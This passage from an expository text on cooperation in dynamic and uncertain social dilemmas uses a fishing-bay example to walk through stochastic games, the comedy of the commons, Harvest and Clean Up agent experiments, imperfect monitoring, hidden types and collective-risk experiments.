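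A four-player version tested how sharply the resource should respond to defection. Cooperation reached 90% when a single defection wiped out the benefit of contributing, 77% when the benefit shrank step by step, and 15% when it never shrank. In another case, which Hilbe and colleagues call "delayed", the benefit dropped only after more players had defected, and cooperation reached 68%. The delay is measured in defectors rather than years, so this result does not conflict with the bay, where harm that comes later deters much less.

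All these players know which state they are in. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that hiding the state can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game.

### Caring for the future without punishment

A long future can change incentives even among players who never react to each other. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues modelled this for actors such as cities and states that share an environment at risk of collapse. Barfuss's university lecture *Dynamic Interactions* (2024) works through the case of two actors.

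Each year, each actor either pays 5 into a public good, which multiplies contributions by 1.2 and splits them equally, or pays nothing. Mutual cooperation therefore pays 1 each, a lone defector gets 3, a lone cooperator loses 2, and mutual defection pays 0. The environment has a 1 in 50 chance of collapsing each year if both defect and a 1 in 100 chance if one does. After a collapse, both actors suffer a fixed loss every year whatever they do, and the environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovering each year. Barfuss chose these probabilities to resemble climate change, with about 50 years left to avert collapse and thousands of years to recover.

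Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the loss after a collapse is 4 a year. Barfuss's equations then give the long-run payoffs below, as discounted averages per year.

| | This year, if the other cooperates | This year, if the other defects | Long run, if the other cooperates | Long run, if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3.0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.7 |

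The yearly payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the long-run payoffs form a Stag Hunt. An actor expects to do better by cooperating if it thinks the other is at least 18% likely to cooperate. If the yearly loss is large enough, cooperating is better whatever the other does, which Barfuss calls a comedy of the commons. The table below shows the yearly loss at which greed disappears, leaving a Stag Hunt, and the larger loss at which fear disappears too.

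| Discount factor | Value today of one unit in 50 years | Loss that removes greed | Loss that also removes fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Even as the discount factor approaches 1, fear disappears only when the loss reaches about 4 a year. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) explains that the more actors there are, the worse the collapse must be before they cooperate. Barfuss and colleagues found that in large groups the required loss levels off at a fixed amount per actor.

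Although the analysis ends in a two-by-two table, filling in the long-run entries requires knowing the discount factor and the chances of collapse and recovery. Simply repeating the yearly payoffs among actors who cannot retaliate would predict that everyone defects. The model also assumes that all the actors agree about the danger. If one actor expects a yearly loss of 4 and another expects no loss, the first sees a Stag Hunt and the second sees a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that polarised beliefs about climate change threaten international agreements for this reason.

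### Harvest, Clean Up and the Schelling diagram

Players who learn by trial and error face a further problem when harm arrives late, because they have to connect it with its cause. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with software agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They call a sequential social dilemma intertemporal if a defecting policy earns the most over any sufficiently short period. The bay with a five-season delay is an example. After five seasons, an unnoticed overfisher has earned 20 and a restrained crew 15. After seven, the restrained crew is ahead, 21 to 20.

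Hughes and colleagues showed the incentives in larger groups with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots the same two curves as *SocialJax*, a cooperator's payoff and a defector's payoff, against the number of other players who cooperate. A higher defector's curve indicates fear on the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and greed on the right, where most do.

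With two boats, the axis has only two points, so a table can show the whole diagram. Here, overfishing by either boat makes the stock collapse after five seasons, and the totals are undiscounted.

| | Other boat overfishes | Other boat holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, total after 5 seasons | 0 | 15 |
| Overfish, total after 5 seasons | 5 | 20 |
| Hold back, total after 20 seasons | 0 | 60 |
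| Overfish, total after 20 seasons | 5 | 20 |

After five seasons, overfishing has earned a crew more whether or not the other boat holds back. After twenty, the curves cross, and a crew does better by holding back if the other boat does too. A single Schelling diagram therefore doesn't show when payoffs arrive, and the same game can look like a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depending on how many seasons are counted.

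Hughes and colleagues drew their diagrams for two five-agent games in which each agent could see only part of the map. In Harvest, agents spend 1,000 steps collecting apples worth 1 each. An apple regrows in an empty spot at a rate that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
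| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0% | never |

In Harvest, an agent that takes the last apples in a patch gets the reward immediately, but everyone loses the patch for the rest of the game, so agents have to hold back. In Clean Up, they have to do work that benefits the others. Apples grow in a field, and waste gathering in a separate river slows their growth and eventually stops it. Each game begins with so much waste that no apples can grow until somebody leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward by itself, and the agents who stay in the field collect most of the benefit.

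In both games, agents can also fine each other. A fine costs the agent who imposes it 1 and the target 50.

A standard actor-critic learning algorithm failed to sustain cooperation in either game. Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' rewards to penalise inequality. With five agents, agent i received

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/4) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/4) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward, the sums run over the other four agents, and e is a running total of recent rewards that fades over time. The weight α penalises an agent for being behind the others, and β penalises it for being ahead. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If an agent's running total is 10 and the others have nothing, a β of 0.05 costs it half an apple at every step.

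The penalty for being ahead worked well in Clean Up, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. It worked only when most of the group had it, because agents with this penalty were easy to exploit. The penalty for being behind worked better in Harvest. One agent with this penalty was enough, because that agent fined those who took too much, but the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

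When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The agents needed an immediate signal that their current behaviour would cause trouble later. In a discounted sum, a short delay reduces a payoff's value only slightly, but it can prevent a learner from connecting an act with its consequence.

These agents learned each game from scratch, and researchers have since tried similar games with other learners and group sizes. Orchards like Harvest have remained hard to sustain, both for the larger groups that Willis and colleagues trained and for the language models in *OpenSocialJax*. Willis and colleagues also found that total rewards in their version of Clean Up rose steadily with group size, but they had made apples grow faster in larger groups, and they warn that the agents may still have cleaned too little. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation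 in stochastic games* (2026) examines learners' tendency to try actions that do not currently look best.

### People in a changing Prisoner's Dilemma

Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, tested whether people take account of how their choices change the game. The 252 students each played 15 games, with a 0.75 chance of another round after each one. The two states were both Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the low state, mutual cooperation paid each player 100 cents and mutual defection 60. In the high state, the payoffs were 180 and 150.

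Vespa and Wilson varied what determined the state. In some sessions, the players moved from the low state to the high state when both cooperated and fell back when both defected. In others, a coin flip chose the state each round. In the rest, the state stayed the same for the whole game. Vespa and Wilson also made the high state easy or difficult by changing how much a player gained by defecting alone.

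If a player defects in the high state, the partner may respond by defecting permanently. When the state is fixed, the player then loses 30 cents in every later round, or 90 cents in total on average, which was too little to deter defection in the difficult version. When mutual defection also returns both players to the low state, each earns 150 cents for one more round and then 60 a round, so the expected loss grows to about 293 cents. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in the difficult version. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first five rounds of each of the last five games.

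| What determines the state | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole game | 60% | 35% |
| Coin flip each round | 56% | 38% |
| The players' choices | 63% | 61% |

In the easy version, where punishment alone could support cooperation, the rule for changing states made little difference, and a repeated matrix game would have predicted behaviour about as well as the full game. In the difficult version, the fixed game poorly predicted what people did when their own choices determined the state.

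Treating each state as a separate table also gave the wrong prediction for games that never left the low state. That state had the same payoffs in both versions, so people should have cooperated equally often in both. Instead, cooperation was 64% in the easy sessions and 46% in the difficult ones. The gap appeared only as the sessions went on and players gained experience of the difficult high state.

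### Stocks that people build up or use up

A fishing crew can take any amount and the stock can be at any level, so a fishery is harder to keep track of than a game with two states and two actions. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2013), in *The dynamic free rider problem*, gave players this wider choice. In each round, groups of three or five received money to divide between themselves and a shared project that never wore out. Each player earned 2√g in a round from a project of size g, and the game continued with probability 0.75. The 105 participants were students at the California Institute of Technology.

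In half the sessions, players could take money back out of the project. Leaving fish in the sea is this kind of investment, because another boat can take them. In the other sessions, players could not take money out, which makes the project more like an investment in a harbour wall.

An extra unit in the project earns each player 1/√g in the current round. If players can withdraw, the others will respond to a larger project by taking more out, so a player who invests a unit can expect to recover only 1/n of it in the next round, where n is the group size. Players therefore stop investing when 1/√g + 0.75/n = 1. If nobody can withdraw, the unit keeps earning returns and is worth 4/√g to each player over the whole game, so players stop when the project reaches 16. The best size for the whole group is (4n)².

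| Group | Equilibrium size | Best size for the group | Median size after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, can withdraw | 1.8 | 144 | 2.5 |
| 5 players, can withdraw | 1.4 | 400 | 5.5 |
| 3 players, cannot withdraw | 16 | 144 | 73.4 |
| 5 players, cannot withdraw | 16 | 400 | 91.8 |

This equilibrium assumes that players respond only to the size of the project and not to how it got there. If they also punished past behaviour, sufficiently patient groups that could withdraw investments could reach the best size by threatening to strip the project, which groups that could not withdraw could not do. A theory based on punishment therefore predicts at least as much investment where withdrawal is possible, but groups that could withdraw invested far less. Battaglini and colleagues also ran a one-round version whose payoffs included the value of the future but left no room for threats,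 and people contributed about as much as in the full game.

The equilibrium predicted the direction correctly but not the amounts. After ten rounds, the median project in groups that could not withdraw was about seven to nine times as large as predicted, because these groups invested heavily at the start and could not undo it. The medians may depend on few groups, since only about one game in thirteen lasts ten rounds at this continuation rate.

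Experiments on shared resources have found a similar weakness in threats. *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) reports that people found it hard to cooperate even when the incentives to do so were large. The most common behaviour was consistent with looking only at the current stock, although it became less common as the gains from cooperating grew. In earlier experiments by Vespa and Alistair Wilson, most people responded to each other's past choices and reached the efficient outcome when their choices strongly affected both present and future payoffs. When the game had more states, more people looked only at the current state.

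*Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2012) describes an older experiment that points the same way. Each round's harvest raised everyone's later costs, but participants ignored these costs and raced for the resource more than in a game without them. The paper also cites Prajit Dutta's finding that the folk theorem does not always hold in games with a stock.

A fixed payoff table can still suit resources that renew themselves whatever people took the day before, such as space on a road. Botelho and colleagues distinguish these flows from stocks like groundwater, forests and fish. Even a stock may behave like a flow if it recovers fast enough. In the model in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, a high enough regrowth rate removes the dilemma, and lower rates lead to depletion. In the laboratory test, good ecological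 conditions were necessary but not sufficient for groups to manage the resource well.

### How fast players can react

Time can matter even if the payoffs never change. In most repeated-game experiments, everybody chooses at once and then waits for the next round, whereas a fishing crew can respond as soon as it sees the other boat lower its nets.

In a one-minute version of the bay, payoffs could be rates per second and either crew could switch at any time. If the other crew reacts within a second, a crew that defects with t seconds left earns 4 in the first second and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 3 + t. Cooperating to the end would earn 3t, so defecting is better only in the last second and a half. If the minute is divided into eight fixed rounds, defecting is better throughout the last round, which lasts seven and a half seconds. In both cases, each crew can anticipate the other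 and defect a little earlier, but with fast reactions a crew gains very little from each such step.

Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea tested this in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), where pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds. When players could switch at any time, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. With eight rounds in the same minute, the rate was less than half that, and in games played once it was close to zero. As they shortened the rounds, cooperation rose almost linearly towards the continuous level. The payoffs were the same in all these conditions, so the difference in cooperation came from the length of a round.

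In ordinary repeated games, Dal Bó had found more cooperation when the end was random than when players knew the last round. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Maria Bigoni and colleagues found that when players could react almost at once, a known end instead made cooperation easier to reach and sustain. People still defected near the end, but they did so later as they gained experience. A repeated matrix game can represent this as a long series of very short rounds, but people's behavior did not fit well with the usual prediction that cooperation unravels from a known end.

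A shared stock complicates play in continuous time. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs harvested a renewable resource without separate rounds and settled at several different stock levels. Simple rules of thumb kept the resource at about the level of the best equilibrium. Some people also harvested more or less aggressively depending on the initial stock.

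## Does hidden information reduce cooperation?

Players in the one-minute games could respond to a defection almost at once because they could see it. Fishing crews often cannot see what other boats land, and they may not know what other crews care about or how many fish are left. In some experiments, missing information like this makes cooperation harder. In other cases, people cooperate only because they lack some piece of information, and would stop if they learned it.

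### A partner who might reciprocate

Suppose the two boats will fish the first bay, with its payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, for exactly ten seasons. Each crew cares only about its own profit and knows that the other does too. By backward induction, both overfish every season, because restraint in one season can never change what a selfish crew does in the next. The same result holds for any fixed number of rounds. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) started from this result in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, and found it disturbing because people in experiments usually cooperate for at least part of the game.

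Their explanation is that players may be slightly unsure about each other, a doubt they modelled with Harsanyi's method. Chance moves first and selects each player's type, which is whatever that player privately knows about themselves, such as their preferences or habits. An equilibrium then specifies what every possible type does, and players use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs about each other as they play.

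Two seasons are enough to show the effect. The first crew is selfish, and the second plays tit-for-tat with probability p and is otherwise selfish. A selfish crew overfishes in the last season regardless of what happened before, so a selfish second crew gains nothing from early restraint and overfishes in both seasons. That leaves only the first crew's choice in the first season. The table shows the first crew's total profit.

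| First crew's opening | Second crew plays tit-for-tat | Second crew is selfish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the limit | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 6p |
| Overfishes | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 3p |

Keeping to the limit is at least as good as exceeding it when p is 1/3 or more. For other payoffs, the threshold is (P − S)/(R − S). T drops out because the first crew can exploit a tit-for-tat partner once, in either season, and loses nothing by waiting.

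With three seasons, even a selfish second crew may keep to the limit at first. If it overfishes at once, it reveals that it is selfish and earns 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If it keeps to the limit in the first season, the first crew learns nothing about it and keeps to the limit again in the second season, so the second crew can overfish then and earn 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. When p is at least 1/3, both crews keep to the limit in the first season, even if both are selfish.

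In longer games, a much smaller doubt is enough. With n seasons left, the first crew can hold back until the other overfishes. Compared with mutual overfishing, it gains 2 per season against a tit-for-tat partner and loses at most 1 in total against a selfish one, so its average gain is at least 2pn − 1. A selfish partner that imitates tit-for-tat earns nearly as much. If it overfishes, it gains once, but then both boats overfish for the rest of the game, so it keeps up the imitation while enough seasons remain. With the bay's payoffs, the formula of Kreps and colleagues guarantees this whenever more than 52 seasons are left if p is 0.1, or more than 502 if p is 0.01. These thresholds don't depend on the game's length, and Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose.

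Cooperation can arise even if the first crew knows that the second is selfish, as long as the second is not certain that the first knows. The second crew still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the first, and the first pretends to be deceived because it does better that way.

However, the effect depends on what the players are unsure about. If the only uncertainty is about one player's payoffs in each round, both players still defect throughout. If each thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, there are equilibria in which they cooperate until near the end, but also equilibria in which they don't. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that this takes only a very small departure from the assumption that everyone knows the number of rounds, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

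In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and report that it appears to predict behaviour well. Uncertainty about partners can also help software agents learn to reciprocate. In Baker (2020), *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, selfish agents that trained against each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to always defect. Baker then trained agents that shared random amounts of each other's rewards and saw only noisy estimates of those shares. These agents learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more against a program that always defected. They did so even in the ordinary game, where no rewards were shared and no information was hidden.

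### Friendly crews that cannot recognise each other

Hidden types can also prevent cooperation between people who would both welcome it. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) assumes that players get a private psychological premium, which may be negative, from mutual cooperation. Someone with a large premium would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but may not risk cooperating with a stranger whose premium they don't know.

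Suppose some crews in the bay are friendly and value mutual restraint at 5 instead of 3, while the rest are selfish. The boats meet only once. A friendly crew that expects the other crew to hold back with probability q earns 5q by holding back and 1 + 3q by overfishing, so it holds back when q is at least one half. Selfish crews always overfish, so q cannot exceed the share of friendly crews. The table shows how many crews can hold back in equilibrium.

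| Share of friendly crews | Crews can recognise each other's type | Types are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 36% | 60% |

When 40% of crews are friendly, hiding the types prevents cooperation in the 16% of meetings where both crews are friendly. When 60% are friendly, hiding the types makes more crews hold back, because friendly crews no longer know when they are facing a selfish one. But all the additional restraint comes from friendly crews that selfish ones exploit.

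In the 2016 model, repetition can ease the problem because partners learn about each other from their behaviour. The model accounts for cooperation in short games, its decline as the end approaches, and the greater cooperation that several experiments have found when one player moves first and the other sees the move. It assumes that players update their beliefs perfectly, which the paper acknowledges is questionable.

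### Hidden catches and honest mistakes

Crews that trust each other's motives may still be unable to check each other's catch. Economists call it imperfect monitoring when players see only an unreliable sign of what others have done. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter constructed equilibria for this situation in which players respond to a bad sign with a period of punishment and then resume cooperating.

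Suppose neither crew can see the other's catch, but both see the same fish count after each season. The count is poor 10% of the time if both kept to the limit and 50% if one overfished. After a poor count, both crews overfish for a fixed number of seasons, then return to the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crew's long-run profits are as follows.

| Length of punishment | Always keeping to the agreement | Cheating once |
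|---|---|---|
| 1 season | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| 2 seasons | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| 3 seasons | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| Forever | 20.5 | 17.7 |

A two-season punishment is the shortest that deters cheating. With it, the agreement is worth 27.1 to each crew, compared with 30 if both could see everything. The loss comes from punishing when nobody has cheated. Since cheating is unprofitable, both crews know that a poor count was bad luck, but they have to punish anyway, or cheating would become profitable again. Grim trigger, which loses no profit when everyone can see every move, loses almost a third of it here.

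Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people play when moves are sometimes changed by mistake. Their 384 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had chosen. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8.

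When the partner's benefit was 3, cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With the larger benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. With a benefit of 8, they cooperated 78% of the time when the computer made no errors, 82% when it reversed one move in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. Hidden intentions may not explain the whole drop at the higher error rate, because the errors also reduced the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection from 6 points to 4.5.

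People adapted to the noise by punishing more slowly. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating. Comparing tit-for-tat with always defecting predicts cooperation fairly well in games without errors, but it worked less well here. The comparison implied that cooperation would jump when the benefit rose from 4 to 5, but the largest jump came between 3 and 4. The *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

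Noise in the payoffs can reduce or increase cooperation, even when everyone sees every move. Bereby-Meyer and Roth's *The speed of learning in noisy games* found that it made learning to cooperate much harder in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When people met a new opponent each time, noise increased cooperation by slowing its decline. People learn more slowly from unreliable results, so noise reduces cooperation when experience would teach them to cooperate and helps sustain it when experience would teach them to defect. Evans and Sesmero's *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) also found that noise reduced cooperation in a repeated game, where noisy payoffs can lead players to misjudge what their partners did.

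### Not knowing which game it is

A crew may also be unsure about the condition of the bay. Suppose that in half of all seasons, R, S, T and P have their usual values of 3, 0, 4 and 1. In the other half, a large shoal arrives that takes both boats to catch, and the payoffs are 5, 0, 3 and 1, which is a Stag Hunt. If both crews can tell the seasons apart, they overfish in the first kind and cooperate in the second, for an average of 3 each. If neither can, they face the average of the two tables, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3.5 and 1. This is also a Stag Hunt, so two crews that trust each other can cooperate in every season and earn an average of 4 each.

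If only the first crew can tell which kind of season it is, it overfishes in ordinary seasons and cooperates when the shoal arrives. The second crew does best by always cooperating, but it earns less than the first.

| | Second crew can tell | Second crew cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **First crew can tell** | 3, 3 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| **First crew cannot tell** | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Deciding whether to find out is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each crew gains by learning more, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither learns than if both do.

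Whether partial knowledge encourages cooperation depends on how often crews misread the season. Suppose each crew misreads it with probability ν and the other crew always cooperates. A crew that thinks the season is ordinary loses 1 by cooperating if it is right and gains 2 if it is wrong. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 2ν ≥ 1 − ν, or when ν is at least 1/3. Low error rates only reduce payoffs. If ν is 0.1 and both crews act on what they see, their average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.8, because they sometimes miss the shoal.

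Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of two agents that learn by trial and error. The agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt with equal probability, and each gets a noisy signal of which game it is. As both agents' noise increases from zero, their rewards first fall. Above a critical noise level, it becomes stable for both to cooperate regardless of the signal, though from some starting points they still end up defecting. When only one agent's signal is noisy enough, that agent learns to cooperate all the time, and the better-informed agent exploits it in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority may have to regulate what information each agent can get, since competing agents are unlikely to stay equally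 ignorant on their own.

Their agents cannot change which game comes next, but fishing crews that misjudge the stock may destroy it. Kleshnina and colleagues studied games in which players' choices do change the state. In some of their two-state games, cooperation was possible only if players knew the state precisely, and in others it was most common when they knew nothing about it. The effect of hiding the state also depends on what else players can see. In Hilbe and colleagues' changing game, players who remember the last round already know the state, so hiding it would change nothing.

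### Not knowing one's place in line

A different kind of ignorance, about one's place in a sequence, could support cooperation in a game that people play only once. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) tested a theory by Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón in which people choose one after another without knowing how many have gone before. In the experiment, groups of five chose in sequence, and each player's choice counted against each of the other four. Mutual cooperation paid 500 tokens, defecting on a cooperator 600, cooperating with a defector 50 and mutual defection 100. Players saw the choices of the two people before them, so only those in the first two positions could work out where they were.

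Suppose everyone cooperates unless they have seen a defection. A player who sees two cooperators could be third, fourth or fifth, so on average three people have already cooperated and one other has yet to choose. Cooperating earns 4 × 500 = 2,000 tokens. Defecting earns an average of 3 × 600 + 100 = 1,900, because anyone still to come will also defect. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only because nobody can be sure of being last. A player who knew they were last would earn 4 × 600 = 2,400 by defecting, and the player before them could foresee this, so cooperation would unravel.

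The 85 participants did not behave this way. Among players who did not know their position, about 41% cooperated after seeing two defections and 37% after seeing one. After seeing two cooperators, when the theory predicts that everyone cooperates, 38% cooperated according to the paper's text and 44% according to one of its tables. The differences were not statistically significant. Anwar and colleagues classified 48% of participants as free-riders, 27.6% as following the theory, 10% as conditional cooperators, and the rest as altruists or people they could not clearly place. Since later players hardly responded to what they saw, cooperating did little to make others cooperate, and defecting paid more.

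*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2024) tested the same idea earlier, with better results. About 25% of players followed the theory, but most of the others were conditional cooperators or altruists, and few were free-riders. Groups of four contributed most when players did not know their position and saw only the previous player's choice. The two studies used different games and participants, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. Hidden positions appear to help when enough people already respond to others' cooperation, but they did not create that response in the later experiment.

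### Distrusting one's own guess

Where hidden information helps cooperation, people still have to act on an estimate. In the two-season bay, the first crew holds back if it believes its partner is at least 1/3 likely to play tit-for-tat. Suppose its best guess is 0.4, but it thinks anything from 0.2 to 0.6 is possible. A crew that is averse to ambiguity, meaning it dislikes relying on uncertain odds, might judge each option by its worst case. At 0.2, holding back earns 2.2 and overfishing earns 2.6, so the crew would overfish even though holding back is better at its best guess of 0.4.

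*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a less extreme form of this caution in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Players care about each other's payoffs to differing degrees. A player with altruism α values a unit for the partner as much as α units for themselves, and knows only their own α. Players also consider more pessimistic versions of their best guess about the partner, giving less weight to versions further from it. The parameter θ measures their confidence in the best guess.

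In Hashidate's example, the payoffs R, S, T and P are 5, 0, 10 and 1, and the best guess is that the partner's α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.11 and 1. A partner is altruistic enough to support cooperation if α is at least 0.43, which has probability 0.64 under this guess. The table shows how lower confidence changes the probability the player acts on.

| Confidence (θ) | Probability that the partner is altruistic enough |
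|---|---|
| Complete | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Below a θ of about 10.3, the probability drops under one half and cooperation unravels, although nobody has become less altruistic.

This example has a problem, because its greed (T − R) is 5 and its fear (P − S) is only 1. Against a cooperator, defecting raises a player's payoff by 5 and lowers the partner's by 5, so only a player with an α of at least 1 cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 9, so an α of 1/9 is enough. Hashidate derives this general pattern elsewhere in the paper, and it implies that a player who becomes more pessimistic about the partner's cooperation should need less altruism to cooperate. The unravelling result instead relies on a simpler rule that ignores how the partner responds, and Hashidate describes that rule as an approximation.

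The argument is stronger when fear exceeds greed. Suppose R, S, T and P are 1, −2, 2 and 0. A player with an α of 0.5 then cooperates if the partner is at least 2/3 likely to do so. If the player's best guess is 0.75 but caution lowers it to 0.6, the player defects. In the first bay, greed and fear are equal, so a crew with an α of at least 1/3 cooperates whatever it expects from the other, and caution about the partner makes no difference. Hashidate also shows that when fear exceeds greed, universal cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria with the same payoffs and the same beliefs about altruism.

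Hashidate proposes a test that measures people's altruism separately from their confidence in their beliefs about a partner. If the theory is right, more confident people should cooperate more often than equally altruistic people who hold the same beliefs with less confidence.

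## Do groups act when the danger point is unknown?

Fishing crews who know and trust each other can still lose their fish if nobody knows how much restraint is enough. A cod stock may recover from heavy fishing if it stays above a certain size but collapse if it falls below, and nobody can know that size in advance. Researchers study this problem with the collective-risk dilemma, the game that Huynh and colleagues gave to language models.

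Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate change. Their players were people, but the rules were the same. Six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to reach a joint target of 120 units, or they risked losing whatever they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the probability of that loss was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1.

Giving nothing made sense at 0.1, because meeting the target is worth its cost to the group only when the probability is above one half. At 0.9, Huynh and colleagues proved that there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either nobody gives anything, or the group gives exactly 120 and no player gives more than 36. This is a six-player Stag Hunt with the added problem of who pays how much. The groups that failed at 0.9 could have met the target without any player having a selfish reason to change their contribution.

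### When a contribution pays

All of Milinski's players knew the target. To see what changes when they don't, it helps to reduce the game to one decision. In Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, each player either pays a fixed share of their endowment or pays nothing, and the group is safe if enough players pay. A payment is decisive only if the group would be exactly one payer short without it. Let r be the probability of loss after a failure, q the chance of being decisive, and c the cost as a share of the endowment. A selfish player gains by paying when

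r × q > c.

Suppose there are six players, the cost is 0.1 and the loss probability is 0.5. Paying is then worthwhile when q is above 0.2. If everyone knows the target is four payers and three others pay, the next player is certain to be decisive and gives up 0.1 to avoid an average loss of 0.5. The four payers end with 0.9 each and the other two keep everything. None of the six can gain by switching.

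If the target is instead equally likely to be any number from one to six, a player's payment is decisive only when the target is exactly one more than the number of others who pay. If three others pay, for example, the target has to be four. The chance of that is 1/6, which is below 0.2, so nobody pays. The group then fails and each player keeps 0.5 on average, although each would have kept 0.9 for certain if all six had paid.

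The unknown target turns the game into an ordinary public goods game. Each payment of 0.1 raises every player's expected payoff by 0.083, so the group gains five times what the payer spends, but the payer gets back less than they spend.

A group can act without knowing the exact target. If the target is equally likely to be three, four or five, five players paying is an equilibrium, because each payer has a 1/3 chance of being decisive. With these costs, the group can tolerate up to four equally likely values. Raising the probability of loss above 0.6 makes paying worthwhile even when the target could be anything from one to six.

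The next two-by-two table gives one player's average payoff when only two people play, with the same cost and loss probability. It leads to the opposite conclusion about uncertainty.

| | Other player pays | Other player does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Target known to be two: pay | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Target known to be two: do not pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target equally likely to be one or two: pay | 0.9 | 0.65 |
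| Target equally likely to be one or two: do not pay | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With a known target of two, the game is a Stag Hunt. With an unknown target, each player is decisive half the time, so contributing is better whatever the other does and the dilemma disappears. A larger group has more possible targets, so each player is less likely to be decisive. With these payoffs, contributing is worthwhile only in groups of up to four.

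### Uncertain damage and an uncertain target

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty about the target and uncertainty about the damage. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and give them to the group. Every chip given paid each member 5 cents. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost money.

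Each group played under one of four conditions. In the first, players knew that the target was 150 chips and the loss €15. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth, both were uncertain. Players knew that all values in a range were equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the actual value at the end. Before buying, each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

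A player's equal share of a known target is 15 chips, which cost €6 and return 75 cents. If the others give their shares, the player pays a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is well above that net cost, so uncertainty about the damage shouldn't matter.

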